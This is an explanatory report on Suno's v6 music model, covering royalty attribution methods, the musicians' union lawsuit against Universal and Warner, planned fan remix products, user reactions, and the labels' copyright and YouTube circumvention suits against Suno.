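The global part of the scores reflects at least some real influence, so subtracting it as an error would discard useful information. Han, Liu and colleagues tested this with two of the methods by removing the tenth of the excerpts with the highest global scores and retraining the models. The retrained models were less likely to produce the original pieces than models retrained without a random tenth. If a recording improves everything a model makes, its rights holders have a reasonable claim to a share of all the revenue from the model. This supports combining a general fee for training with a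 separate payment for recordings that shaped a particular song.

Two pieces in the same cluster shared a genre only 9 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. Genre would therefore be a poor guide to influence if a label set aside the income from jazz prompts for its jazz musicians.

In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties and propose instead keeping a record of which recordings are used. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the Seoul company that built the system they tested, so they have a stake in the result. Their generator, MixAudio, takes no text prompts. The user supplies licensed recordings, and the software logs which ones it uses for each instrument.

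A log is evidence only that a recording was used as input, so Kim and colleagues also checked whether the recording affected the music, and it did. When they swapped one reference recording for another, the generated part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the same as for two unrelated clips (0.66). They also searched the output for copies of training music missing from the log and found few.

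This approach suits remixes well because Suno would know which song each fan had started from and could pay that song's owners without estimating anything. It would not help Suno with ordinary text prompts.

### The session musicians' lawsuit

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union whose tens of thousands of members in the United States and Canada include session musicians, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026 over money from AI deals. The claim against Warner concerns its deals with Suno and Udio, while the claim against Universal concerns only Udio, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026).

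The case depends on the union's contract with the record companies, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. Under Article 21, a company that uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement" has to pay the musicians who played on it what they would have earned under the union's agreement for that purpose. If a label licensed an album track to a film, for example, the players would get the union's film rate. For certain uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives them a set percentage of the label's licence income.

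The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed on 24 July, alleges that the labels breached their contract by paying the musicians nothing for AI training, which the union claims is a new use. It also alleges that they breached it by withholding required information, including which recordings they licensed, who played on them and when the licences began. The union wants damages and a ruling that the labels broke the contract.

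The union has not seen the AI deals. It makes many of its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but can't yet prove, and relies partly on press releases and news reports. It also quotes the labels' 2024 lawsuits, in which the labels warned that AI-generated music would dilute human artists' royalties.

Universal calls Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On this reading, the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate, and none exists for AI training. The two sides are negotiating their next contract, with AI at the centre of the talks, so Warner accused the union of trying "to place a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". Universal said in June that it would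 rather resolve the matter in negotiations, according to the Swedish outlet Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026).

The labels' argument about payment is serious because the clause bases musicians' pay on another agreement, and if there is none, a court would have to invent a rate. The union can reply that it has had such clauses since the 1940s to cover unforeseen technologies. The union's claim about information looks stronger, since a label can list the recordings it licensed without knowing what rate applies. But that claim could fail too if the judge decides that Article 21 doesn't cover AI training.

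Both labels asked the court in August to dismiss the case, and the union filed its opposition in September. Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the motions on 15 September, according to the latest available report, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he dismisses the case, the musicians will have to win any payment in the contract talks. If he lets it continue, the union could demand the AI deals in discovery, including the Suno agreement that Universal and Sony failed to obtain in Boston. Universal is a defendant alongside Warner in New York, so the court would probably restrict who could read that agreement.

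A union victory would help the instrumentalists, arrangers and copyists covered by the contract, but not necessarily featured singers, whose share of the Suno money depends on their own agreements with their labels.

### The planned artist products

Suno describes v6 as the first of two phases. In the second, it plans products built around individual artists, which would let fans remix those artists' work and make music with it. Artists can choose to take part and "get paid when they do", Shulman wrote at the launch. Brody told Engadget that these products would create additional income for participating artists.

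Suno subscribers currently own the songs they generate, but Brody told Music Business Worldwide that some of the rights in artist-based songs will differ because "it's no longer original music creation". He did not say who would own a remix or whether a fan could release it.

Suno has also left most of the commercial terms open. The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) noted that Suno had given no firm launch date, no price for fans and no formula for paying artists. The paid fan remixes do not appear to have launched between September and early November, when Suno's three plans offered only the general v6 models.

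Suno already has much of the technology for the planned fan remixes. It has let users remix each other's songs since May 2025 (Suno, 2025). They can cover a song, extend it or reuse its prompt, and they can see every remix others have made of it. The song's owner can turn remixing off. Suno could use the links between songs and their remixes to count how often fans remix an artist, but so far it has not announced a way to turn that count into a payment.

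The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is letting fans remix his original songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and production style. He told Axios that he first used Suno out of curiosity several years ago and wasn't impressed, but he came back as it improved. He now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos before finishing the songs with his producers.

Gatie expects such "interactive listening" to become huge, and he said it would greatly benefit artists "if there is a way to monetize it". His trial tests whether fans enjoy making remixes, but it can't yet show whether they would pay for them or how much of the money an artist would keep. Axios did not report how many fans have taken part.

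### Which permissions a remix needs

Gatie's own songs are probably an easy case. A remix can involve the recording, the composition and the singer's voice, and a different person or company may control each one. The permissions needed depend on what the fan does.

| What the fan makes | Recording | Composition | Singer's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drums under the original vocal | Yes | Yes | Usually comes with the recording |
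| The original music with new words in the singer's voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same song by a generated singer | No | Yes | No |
| A new song in the singer's voice | Not for the song itself | No | Yes |

To let a fan put new drums under Whitney Houston's version of "I Will Always Love You", Suno would need permission from Sony and Dolly Parton. If the fan also wanted Houston to sing different words, Suno would need permission from whoever controls the rights to her voice. Sony is suing Suno, so the remix is impossible for now, even if everyone else agrees.

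If fans used a generated singer, Sony's and Houston's rights would no longer be involved, but Parton could still refuse to let fans rewrite her lyrics. In the case in the table's last row, a model usually has to learn the singer's voice from recordings, so the label might have to agree to that training even though the new song contains none of its audio.

Many pop songs also have several writers with different publishers. A Warner singer might want to join while a co-writer signed to Universal's publishing company refuses, and Warner's promises about consent cannot bind writers signed elsewhere. The first artists on such a service may therefore be those who write their own material, like Gatie, or singers whose label also publishes their songs.

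These permissions also determine how many people share the money from one remix. Kim and colleagues designed MixAudio to log the source of a part's timbre separately from the source of its harmony, so that timbre can count towards the recording and harmony towards the composition. They stress that this division is based on how their model behaves, not on copyright law. Suno and its partners would still have to agree how much each right is worth.

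### Remix plans at other companies

Spotify is developing its own tool for fan-made covers and remixes and plans to sell it as an extra for Premium subscribers. Universal was the first company to license it, in May 2026, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, followed on 4 August, according to Music Business Worldwide. By October, Believe and TuneCore artists could opt in too.

Spotify's big advantage over Suno is its partnership with Universal. It also already has a system for counting and paying for plays, and its subscribers are there to hear artists they know. Suno has better reason to think its customers want to make music, since nearly all of them already do. It would still have to persuade people who enjoy making their own songs to pay to change someone else's.

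Kyncl expects both Klay and Stability AI to offer remix tools, but less is known about their plans. Udio is building a remix service with Universal and Warner. Warner can earn money from whichever service succeeds, so it has less at stake in Suno's second phase than Suno does.

### Labels now, artists later

Kyncl's promise of a share in the subscription money is one reply to The Next Web's complaint that Suno pays labels now and artists nothing until the second phase. Believe's Denis Ladegaillerie gave another in Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, saying that the partnership gives artists "a meaningful choice" and lets them share in the value that AI creates. Both men are describing money that passes through their own companies, but neither says when or how much his company will pay.

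Labels commonly send royalty statements every three or six months, so some delay is normal, and a Warner singer might not see money from September until 2027. Her first statements should at least show whether Warner lists Suno separately. If Warner combines all AI income in one line, she won't be able to check Kyncl's promise.

The size of the payments matters as much as their timing, because AI songs also cost musicians money. Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer co-leading a class action against Suno and Udio, told Planet Money that human and AI-made songs compete for the same pool of streaming money. CISAC, the confederation of collecting societies, has projected that generative AI could put 24 per cent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, but the law firm Venable (2026) cautions against treating such studies as definitive forecasts.

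The loss from streaming so far is probably much smaller. A singer who earns 10,000 dollars a year from streaming would lose about 50 dollars if AI songs took 0.5 per cent of a fixed pool, the upper limit of Ladegaillerie's estimate in April. In the example above, she would receive 75 dollars from Suno under the catalogue method, which would more than cover the loss. If AI songs reached 5 per cent of streams, she would lose about 500 dollars, and only payment by actual use would make up for it.

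## Users' complaints about v6

There is little first-hand evidence of how Suno's users reacted to v6 in September 2026. Press reports on the launch relied mainly on Suno's executives. The most detailed user account is Roo Knows' summary of notes by a Japanese reviewer who tested v6 on launch day. A few readers also left comments on other sites. None of these sources quotes a dated complaint about v6 from Reddit, Discord or an app store.

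Complaints about Suno's earlier models are much better documented than those about v6. They cover many of the same subjects, so they give some idea of what users would have complained about whatever music Suno had trained v6 on.

### Sound and prompts

If v6 sounds much like v5.5, as the Japanese reviewer found, it will mainly disappoint people who disliked v5.5, and many apparently did. In August, Zinstrel's *What If We're Wrong About Suno?* (2026), from a newsletter about AI music, reported heavy criticism of v5.5 on Discord and Reddit, where daily users called it a step backward. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* listed hiss, distortion, flat vocals and an inconsistent workflow among the problems, but described the reaction as split. Another article on the same site, *How has Suno V5.5 Update Gone For You?*, found the basic sound quality better than before.

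Blind listening tests also slightly favoured v5.5 over v5. Those tests used instrumental music, so they could not detect flat vocals, but the results suggest that a model can improve on average while its most active users complain about it.

The model before that, v5, had the opposite fault. In *Suno's upgraded AI music generator is technically impressive, but still soulless*, a review for The Verge, O'Brien found v5's vocals too close to perfect to be believably human. Some people will therefore dislike the vocals of any new Suno model, so a few posts calling v6's singing lifeless would not show that v6 was worse than v5.

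The clearest complaint about how v6 handles prompts is the Japanese reviewer's criticism of the Variety slider. A commenter on Schmahl's Gearnews article, who did not say whether he had tried v6, had a broader objection. He wanted Suno to act like a studio assistant and turn his demo into a fuller production without changing its structure or adding anything he hadn't asked for. Max Mode, which is meant partly for faithful covers, might do some of this.

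### Older models and unfinished work

In May 2026, paying users could still choose v3.5, v4, v4.5, v5 or v5.5, according to Contrary Research. A subscriber who disliked v5.5 could go back to v4.5. Suno removed that choice with v6, so users' complaints could now be about losing access to older models as well as disliking the new one.

There is little evidence that users missed a particular model. On Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, one commenter told another that the label deals probably explained "why 4.5 is not staying up". The other person had apparently asked about v4.5, but the reply doesn't show how much they minded losing it. Roo Knows complained more directly that v6 offered no way to return to v5.5 for people whose work suited it.

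There are no confirmed complaints from September that custom models changed after Suno moved them to v6, or that half-finished songs no longer matched, though both problems are plausible. The closest precedent is a dispute in May over Personas, a feature that saves a singing voice for use in later songs. *Suno review (2026)*, on the blog of the software vendor eesel AI, reported that after an update several users found their saved voices replaced by a generic one for the genre. Someone halfway through an album would then have had a different singer on the remaining songs. Suno had not acknowledged a fault when the review came out.

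### Limits, price and the label deals

Roo Knows objected that 96 per cent of a Pro subscriber's credits can never produce a song they are allowed to release, which restates the limit of one download for every 25 songs. More usefully, it calculated that someone who releases one song a week pays about 2.31 dollars per song on Pro and 6.92 dollars on Premier, and never reaches the cap on either plan.

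In August, one of Zinstrel's readers accused Suno of raising prices fourfold without telling anyone. The reader did not say which price, and Suno's monthly plan prices were the same in November as in June. In the same comment, the reader accused Suno of ignoring feedback and deleting comments, but called its models "still, pretty great".

The other two commenters on Schmahl's article objected to Suno's partners more than to its songs. One asked how much executives at Warner and BMG had received for selling musicians out. The second said he had been signed to BMG in the early 2000s and asked whether he had a choice about his music going to Suno. BMG has not clearly answered this in public.

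### Praise for v6

Most of the praise was for editing. Schmahl thought v6 gave producers much more creative control and recommended its sampling and editing functions to anyone in production. A Product Hunt commenter who introduced v6 to other users also called editing "the useful change" and mentioned replacing a chorus and changing a single lyric.

Another commenter there had loved Suno since its first version but was only about to try v6. A longer review on the same page, which did not mention v6, praised Suno for suggesting melodies and hooks that a musician can rebuild with real instruments.

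The Japanese reviewer's liking for v6-mini is better evidence than any of these comments, because it came from using the model.

### How far to trust the posts

If 1,000 of Suno's 2 million subscribers had posted complaints about v6, that would be 0.05 per cent of subscribers. People who post in a forum about Suno probably use it more than most and notice changes that casual users would miss. Their posts can therefore reveal a real fault, but they don't reliably show how many people it affects.

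Some publications that report users' opinions have a commercial interest in the subject. Roo Knows advertises its prompts as a cure for Suno's "unpredictable outputs", so it gains if readers think the model is hard to control. Zinstrel describes itself as bearish on Suno, and its author writes "courtesy of" Versey.ai, another composition platform. Neither interest makes the reports false, and both publications also include points in Suno's favour.

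App-store ratings come from many more people, but the average changes slowly. In May, two months after the much-criticised v5.5 came out, Suno had an average App Store rating of 4.9 out of 5 from 158,000 ratings. If the exact average was 4.9, it would take about 2,000 new one-star ratings, and no higher ones, to lower the displayed score to 4.8. Individual reviews dated after 9 September would be far more informative than the average.

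### Could users hear the new training data?

According to Roo Knows, people on Reddit worried before the launch that a model trained on licensed music would be safer and duller than the old ones, and a few said they would cancel as soon as it came out. Users who expected v6 to be dull and knew they were listening to it were likely to find it somewhat dull.

Users can easily blame the wrong cause for a fault, as the dispute over Personas shows. In a Reddit post of 28 May, quoted by eesel AI, one user said an update had completely broken Suno's vocals and things had become worse "ever since WB bought them out". Warner had not bought Suno, and v6, the first model developed with the labels, was still more than three months away. Suno's deal with Warner might have led it to change other software, but a switch to licensed training data could not have caused the fault.

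In September, users had even more possible causes to choose from.

| Change | When it arrived | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of uploads and lyrics | Announced 6 August | Suno refuses a recording or a line |
| Download caps | 3 September | Fewer finished songs leave the site |
| New training data | 9 September | Some styles or voices sound weaker or stronger |
| New model design and preference tuning | 9 September | Songs sound more polished or more alike |
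| Variety slider | With v6 | A song ignores part of the style prompt |
| Max Mode | With v6 | Long songs drift in the cheaper standard mode |

Missing training data would be more likely to weaken particular styles than to add hiss to everything. If v6 made good house music but poor country ballads, and v5.5 had done both well, that would be a reason to suspect a gap in the licensed catalogue. But preference tuning could also weaken country ballads if most users chose other kinds of music.

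Comparing v6 with old favourites is also biased against v6. Imagine a user who made 20 songs from one prompt with v5.5, kept the best and deleted the rest. If v6 were exactly as good as v5.5, its first song from that prompt would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating the one she kept. She could easily conclude that the new model was worse.

It would be fairer to compare v6's songs with everything v5.5 made from the same prompts, including the rejects, without knowing which model made which song. If listeners preferred one model 60 per cent of the time, a test would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For a preference of 55 per cent, it would need about 780.

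Even that test would show only whether v6 was better or worse, not why. To isolate the effect of the training data, Suno would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the old recordings and one on the new data, and let people compare them. Users cannot do this, so their posts are weak evidence for or against licensed training.

### Suno's response

In its v6 FAQ, Suno directed people who preferred an older model to a tutorial and said it had designed v6 to support all the ways people had liked working before. A tutorial can help users with prompts that v6 interprets differently from older models, but not with getting a sound that v6 hasn't learned to make.

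Suno's *What's New* page lists the company's other changes to the service up to 23 November. Most of the changes that Suno attributed to feedback were in Studio. Users had told Suno that the settings for audio clips were small and hard to find, so it moved them to a larger panel. Poor detection of the first beat in new clips had forced people to align them by hand, so Suno improved the detection. It also made the conversion of MIDI notes into audio more accurate.

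These repairs are useful, but only Premier subscribers have Studio. Zinstrel had complained in August that Suno did not seem to consult its user communities meaningfully. The repairs show that Suno acts on some feedback, mainly from subscribers to its most expensive plan.

Suno also let Premier subscribers share custom models with collaborators and doubled the amount of material they can put into each model. Adding more songs might help subscribers restore the earlier sound of custom models that changed character in September. Suno presented the change as a tool for collaboration, not as a fix for altered models.

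The page does not mention the return of an older model, a correction to v6's sound or refunds. Suno may have improved v6 without announcing it. The page also omits BMG's music, which Suno said in September it was adding to the model. Suno may also have refunded individual subscribers, which a list of new features would not record.

### Subscriptions and rival services

The latest public figures for Suno's subscribers and revenue are from February, seven months before v6, so they cannot show whether anyone left because of it. If 1 per cent of subscribers had cancelled, Suno would have lost about 20,000 customers and 3 million dollars in annual revenue. New customers could offset a loss of that size, so even up-to-date totals might not reveal it.

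A drop in subscribers in September would also be hard to interpret, because the download caps began six days before v6. Someone who cancelled on 10 September could have been angry about either. Annual subscribers might stop using Suno at once but not be counted as lost until their plans expired, in some cases in summer 2027.

Zinstrel's reporting from August suggests that users who threaten to leave Suno often stay. Many creators told the newsletter that moving elsewhere was too hard after they had spent so much time and money on Suno. One said he would stop making AI music if Suno closed or changed beyond recognition. Creators who left would also lose an audience, since Suno links are the norm at the online listening parties where thousands of them play each other their songs.

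Zinstrel found creators more open to other services than before, and named Soundverse, Mozart and ElevenMusic as competitors. ElevenMusic already offers users ways to earn money from their songs. Subscribers who have just lost v5.5 must learn a new model even if they stay with Suno, so switching now takes relatively less extra effort. There are no public figures on how many people switched after 9 September.

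## The lawsuits by Universal and Sony

Universal and Sony have two copyright lawsuits against Suno in the federal court in Boston. They filed the first, which covers 560 recordings, jointly with Warner in June 2024. They filed the second, which covers another 60,202, on 18 September 2026. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV is handling both. Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube and says this was fair use. Saylor is unlikely to rule on that defence before the second half of 2027.

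### How the first case began

Before they sued, the labels accused Suno of training on their recordings. Suno replied that its training data was "confidential business information" and that training would be fair use, according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The labels therefore looked for evidence in the songs Suno made.

They wrote prompts that described a famous recording by its decade, genre and type of singer, and supplied the original lyrics. Suno produced 29 songs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", one of which had the rhythm of the original chorus and a similar melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". Another Suno song opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, a short sound that identifies his work, although his name was not in the prompt.

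The melodies are fairly weak evidence that Suno copied Universal's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", because a model could have learned the tune from someone else's cover. The producer tag is better evidence because it is a recorded sound, but it appears on songs by several artists, so it doesn't identify a particular recording.

Suno soon made these tests less important. In its first answer, in August 2024, it admitted training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open internet", according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained*. It said these were tens of millions of recordings, presumably including some that the labels owned. Suno thus stopped disputing most of the facts about copying and relied on fair use. But the admission did not identify any specific recordings, and the labels have to prove infringement of each one.

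### Matching the training files

The labels used Audible Magic's fingerprinting software to find their recordings in the training data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*, the labels' experts made two trips, totaling two weeks, to a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers to fingerprint every training file. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic for matching.

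The labels said the results showed that Suno had trained on "millions" of their recordings. They sought to sue over only some of them. Sony checked which matches it had registered with the Copyright Office. Universal started from recordings it had used in earlier lawsuits, confirmed its rights and consulted artists' representatives. On 21 May 2026, the labels asked Saylor to add 61,026 recordings to the case.

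Suno objected that the extra recordings would delay a ruling on fair use and that the labels had waited too long. The labels blamed Suno for the wait. Both sides had a point. Suno agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 but withdrew its consent on 8 July, and the experts could not start until 3 November. The labels received the final matches on 15 January but took another four months to file their request.

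The two sides also disagreed about whether to disclose publicly how many files Suno had trained on. Suno said publishing the number would cause it "competitive harm". The labels replied that Suno had already admitted to tens of millions, so a slightly more precise figure could hardly help a competitor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*.

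Saylor refused to add the recordings on 18 August. He wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but that so many new works would slow and complicate the case. He said Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use, which he expected to resolve the main issue. He noted that the labels could sue over the extra recordings separately, Music Business Worldwide reported.

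### Taking audio from YouTube

Stream-ripping means saving a permanent copy of audio that a site offers only for streaming. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube using free software tools. On 19 September 2025, the labels tried to add a stream-ripping claim to their lawsuit. Anthropic had agreed weeks earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* linked the two events.

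Saylor allowed the new claim on the same day that he refused the extra recordings, and the labels filed their amended complaint on 25 August 2026. It makes three claims:

1. Suno infringed copyright in recordings made since 15 February 1972.
2. Suno infringed the labels' rights in older recordings, which have separate federal protection under the Music Modernization Act.
3. Suno illegally circumvented technology that YouTube uses to control access to recordings.

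In its answer of 1 September, Suno (2026) admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a downloading tool, but denied that this was illegal. The labels had also accused it of using a similar tool, YT-DL, which Suno did not mention in its reply to that allegation. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* pointed out that Suno's first answer had not named any source for its recordings.

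The labels no longer need to prove that Suno used YouTube, but they still have to show that using YT-DLP broke the law. They also have to show which of their recordings came from YouTube, since Suno did not say that all its training data did.

### The second case

Universal, Sony and nine Sony affiliates filed the second lawsuit on 18 September 2026. It covers 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than the labels had tried to add to the first case. According to PayAuthors, it makes the same three types of claim as the first. It also challenges how Suno trained v6, as Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

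Suno answered the second suit on 20 October. It repeated that it had used YT-DLP and said it didn't know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Its defences largely match those in the first case.

On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he decides on fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno says the facts, claims and defences are the same in both cases, and it cites Saylor's remark in August that he could pause a parallel case. In June, Suno had told him that a separate lawsuit was "the proper course" for any additional recordings. If he grants the pause, the second case will make little progress before 2028 unless the ruling on fair use comes quickly.

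The labels would find it hard to object to a pause for the older models, because in May they themselves proposed that Saylor decide fair use before the two sides examined who owned the new recordings. They have a better argument against a pause for v6, because a ruling on the older models would not establish what Suno used to train it. A complete pause would also delay their access to v6's training data, although Suno says it is preserving the relevant data.

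### What Suno could have to pay

A US copyright owner can choose statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work, instead of proving its losses. The range allowed for that sum depends on the infringer's state of mind.

| Award per recording | When it applies | 560 recordings | 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | Minimum for innocent infringement | 112,000 dollars | 12 million dollars |
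| 750 dollars | Ordinary minimum | 420,000 dollars | 45 million dollars |
| 30,000 dollars | Ordinary maximum | 16.8 million dollars | 1.8 billion dollars |
| 150,000 dollars | Maximum for wilful infringement | 84 million dollars | 9.03 billion dollars |

The labels are seeking up to the maximum damages, which for both cases together would be about 9.1 billion dollars. That is 30 times the annual revenue Suno reported in February and more than the 5.4 billion dollars at which its investors valued the company in June.

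An award of that size is very unlikely. The labels would have to defeat the fair use defence, prove that they own every recording and registered it properly, and show that Suno infringed wilfully. Even then, a jury could choose a much lower figure. US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so Suno could argue that ten tracks from an album justify only one award. The labels can reply that they sell and license the tracks separately.

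Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew that it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The labels quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who called lawsuits from labels "the risk we had to underwrite". He also said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with deals from labels. His remarks show that he expected lawsuits, but not that Suno expected to lose them. If Suno reasonably believed that training was fair use, its infringement might not be wilful even if the court disagrees.

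Suno claims that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the award to 200 dollars per recording. Courts generally give this defence no weight if the infringer had access to a copy with a proper copyright notice. The labels point out that the descriptions of their official YouTube uploads include the ℗ symbol, which marks a copyrighted recording. A court would have to decide whether a notice in a video description is enough.

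Anthropic's settlement, at roughly 3,000 dollars per book, gives a more realistic idea of the amounts involved. At the same rate, Suno would owe about 182 million dollars for all 60,762 recordings. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic settled over books from pirate libraries after the court had sided with it on training itself. The number of recordings could rise, since the labels say their two lists contain only a fraction of the matches. However, copyright owners normally have only three years to sue, and Suno already argues that some claims are too late.

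The circumvention claim could add up to 2,500 dollars in damages for each act of circumvention. If downloading one recording counts as one act, the maximum is 1.4 million dollars in the first case and 150.5 million in the second, less than 2 per cent of the maximum for infringement. The claim matters to the labels mainly because it might survive if Suno wins on fair use. In that case, the most Suno could owe in the two lawsuits, counting both types of claim, would fall from about 9.27 billion dollars to about 152 million.

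### Fair use in other AI cases

The most relevant US decisions are the three from 2025 on Ross Intelligence, Anthropic and Meta. The table shows which side each judge favoured on each fair use factor. The Anthropic entries cover only the training of the company's models, not its library of pirated books.

| Factor | Ross Intelligence (Bibas) | Anthropic (Alsup) | Meta (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
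| Purpose of the use | Copyright owner | AI company | AI company |
| Nature of the work | AI company | Copyright owner | Copyright owner |
| Amount taken | AI company | AI company | AI company |
| Effect on the market | Copyright owner | AI company | AI company, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

In all three of these decisions, the side that won on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market also won overall. None of them binds Saylor, but Suno has already cited the Anthropic and Meta rulings to him.

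### Purpose, nature and amount

Suno describes training as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public". Nobody listened to its copies of the recordings. Its software took statistical information from them and used it to make new songs. Suno says these songs do not infringe and calls the process "quintessential fair use".

The labels say that Suno's copies served the same purpose as their originals, which is to entertain people with music. They rely on the 2023 case on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair. They also stress that Suno earns more when its users make more songs.

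The disagreement depends partly on whether a judge looks at the training or at the product. Alsup called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. The labels' tests are meant to rule out that argument for Suno. But the tests used the original lyrics and very specific prompts, so Suno can reply that the results are weak evidence of what its users normally make.

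The nature of the works favours the labels because music is creative work, which is close to the core of what copyright protects. Authors won this factor against Anthropic and Meta but still lost their cases.

Suno copied whole recordings, which seems to help the labels on the fair use factor that weighs the amount taken. But judges also consider whether the use required complete copies and how much of the originals reached the public. Under that approach, Suno has a good chance of winning this factor, as Anthropic and Meta did. The labels would do better if they could show that recognisable parts of their recordings appear in Suno's songs, which they have not alleged so far.

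### The market for training licences

The labels say that unlicensed training deprives them of two kinds of licence fee. Advertisers could generate a similar song almost for free instead of paying for the original, and AI companies could train on recordings without paying the labels.

Judges have disagreed about whether the loss of training fees counts as harm to the copyright owner. Alsup and Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, because an owner is entitled to a training fee only if training requires permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross.

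The labels can cite Suno's own licences as evidence that such a market exists. When Levenson refused to let the labels see the Warner agreement, he wrote that settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on markets for intellectual property. The labels called the agreement "a forward-looking commercial arrangement". Complete Music Update (2026) reported that Sony makes a similar argument against Udio.

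The Believe licence may be the labels' best example, because neither Suno nor Believe presented it as a settlement of past claims. Suno can reply that a licence for artists who opt in does not show that it could have licensed tens of millions of recordings in 2023. However many licences they cite, Universal and Sony still need to persuade Saylor to reject the circularity argument.

### Market dilution

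The labels also argue that Suno's songs could overwhelm the market for human-made recordings even if none of them copies a song the labels own. On streaming services, every play of a generated song leaves a smaller share of the royalty pool for other music. The labels say this could "substantially dilute" artists' royalties, quoting an open letter from more than 200 musicians.

Alsup dismissed a similar argument from authors, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, since a child cannot produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He warned that generative AI could flood the market with songs as well as books, and he suggested that copyright owners would often win on the market factor because of dilution. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered hardly any evidence of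 dilution.

Universal and Sony have started collecting evidence. According to PayAuthors, their second complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026. The share had been 44 per cent earlier in the year. These figures cover songs from every generator, not just Suno.

The number of uploads is a poor measure of lost income. If Deezer receives 50,000 AI songs in a day and nobody plays them, those songs don't reduce the royalties paid to others. In April, Believe's Denis Ladegaillerie said AI music made up less than 0.5 per cent of streams. The labels need data on how often AI songs are played, how often they replace recordings in playlists or advertisements, and how much of this comes from Suno. They can also argue that future harm counts under the law, so a small loss today does not defeat their claim.

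Suno also has an argument that was not available to Anthropic or Meta. A human band may legally compete with Universal by recording soundalikes, so Suno can argue that competition from its own soundalikes is not a harm that copyright prevents. The labels answer that a human band would not have to copy millions of recordings first.

v6 complicates this argument for both sides. If it contains nothing from Universal or Sony and its songs take just as many listeners, the dilution would probably have happened without their recordings. Suno could then say that its use of those recordings did not cause the harm. But the same result would suggest that Suno had never needed to copy them, and the labels could use that to attack its justification for doing so. They also deny that v6 is independent of the earlier models.

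### YouTube's rolling cipher

The circumvention claim depends on how YouTube protects its files. Every video has a page address that users see and a separate, hidden address for the media file. YouTube encrypts the file address with the rolling cipher, a method that it changes periodically. The labels say that Suno's tools defeated the cipher to reach the files.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, but it does not forbid circumventing technology that only prevents copying. Suno argues that the cipher controls copying, not access, because YouTube lets anyone watch its videos. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports Suno's argument that the labels were confusing the two kinds of control.

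The labels reply that hearing a stream is different from having access to the underlying file, and that YouTube lets the public hear the stream but uses the cipher to withhold the file. They cite a Virginia case against the operator of stream-ripping sites, in which the court noted that several other courts had found such sites illegal. The case is a weak precedent for a contested technical question because the operator had stopped defending himself.

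Part of the answer depends on how YT-DLP finds a video's hidden address. A web browser also has to find this address to play the video, and does so with code that YouTube supplies. If YT-DLP runs the same code, Suno can argue that it only used a key YouTube gives every visitor. The labels can argue that YouTube gives out the key for playback, not for making permanent copies.

Saylor found the claim plausible enough to proceed but did not decide it. He wrote that it was not yet clear how the tools work, and that they might reach the content through authorised means or bypass the protection. Two days later he relied on this ruling to let a similar claim continue in a proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice.

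The labels argue that fair use is not a defence to circumvention. They quote a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington said fair use does not guarantee access to a work by the user's "preferred technique". Suno called the new claim "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine". Avoiding fair use may well be part of the labels' motive, but that would not make the claim invalid.

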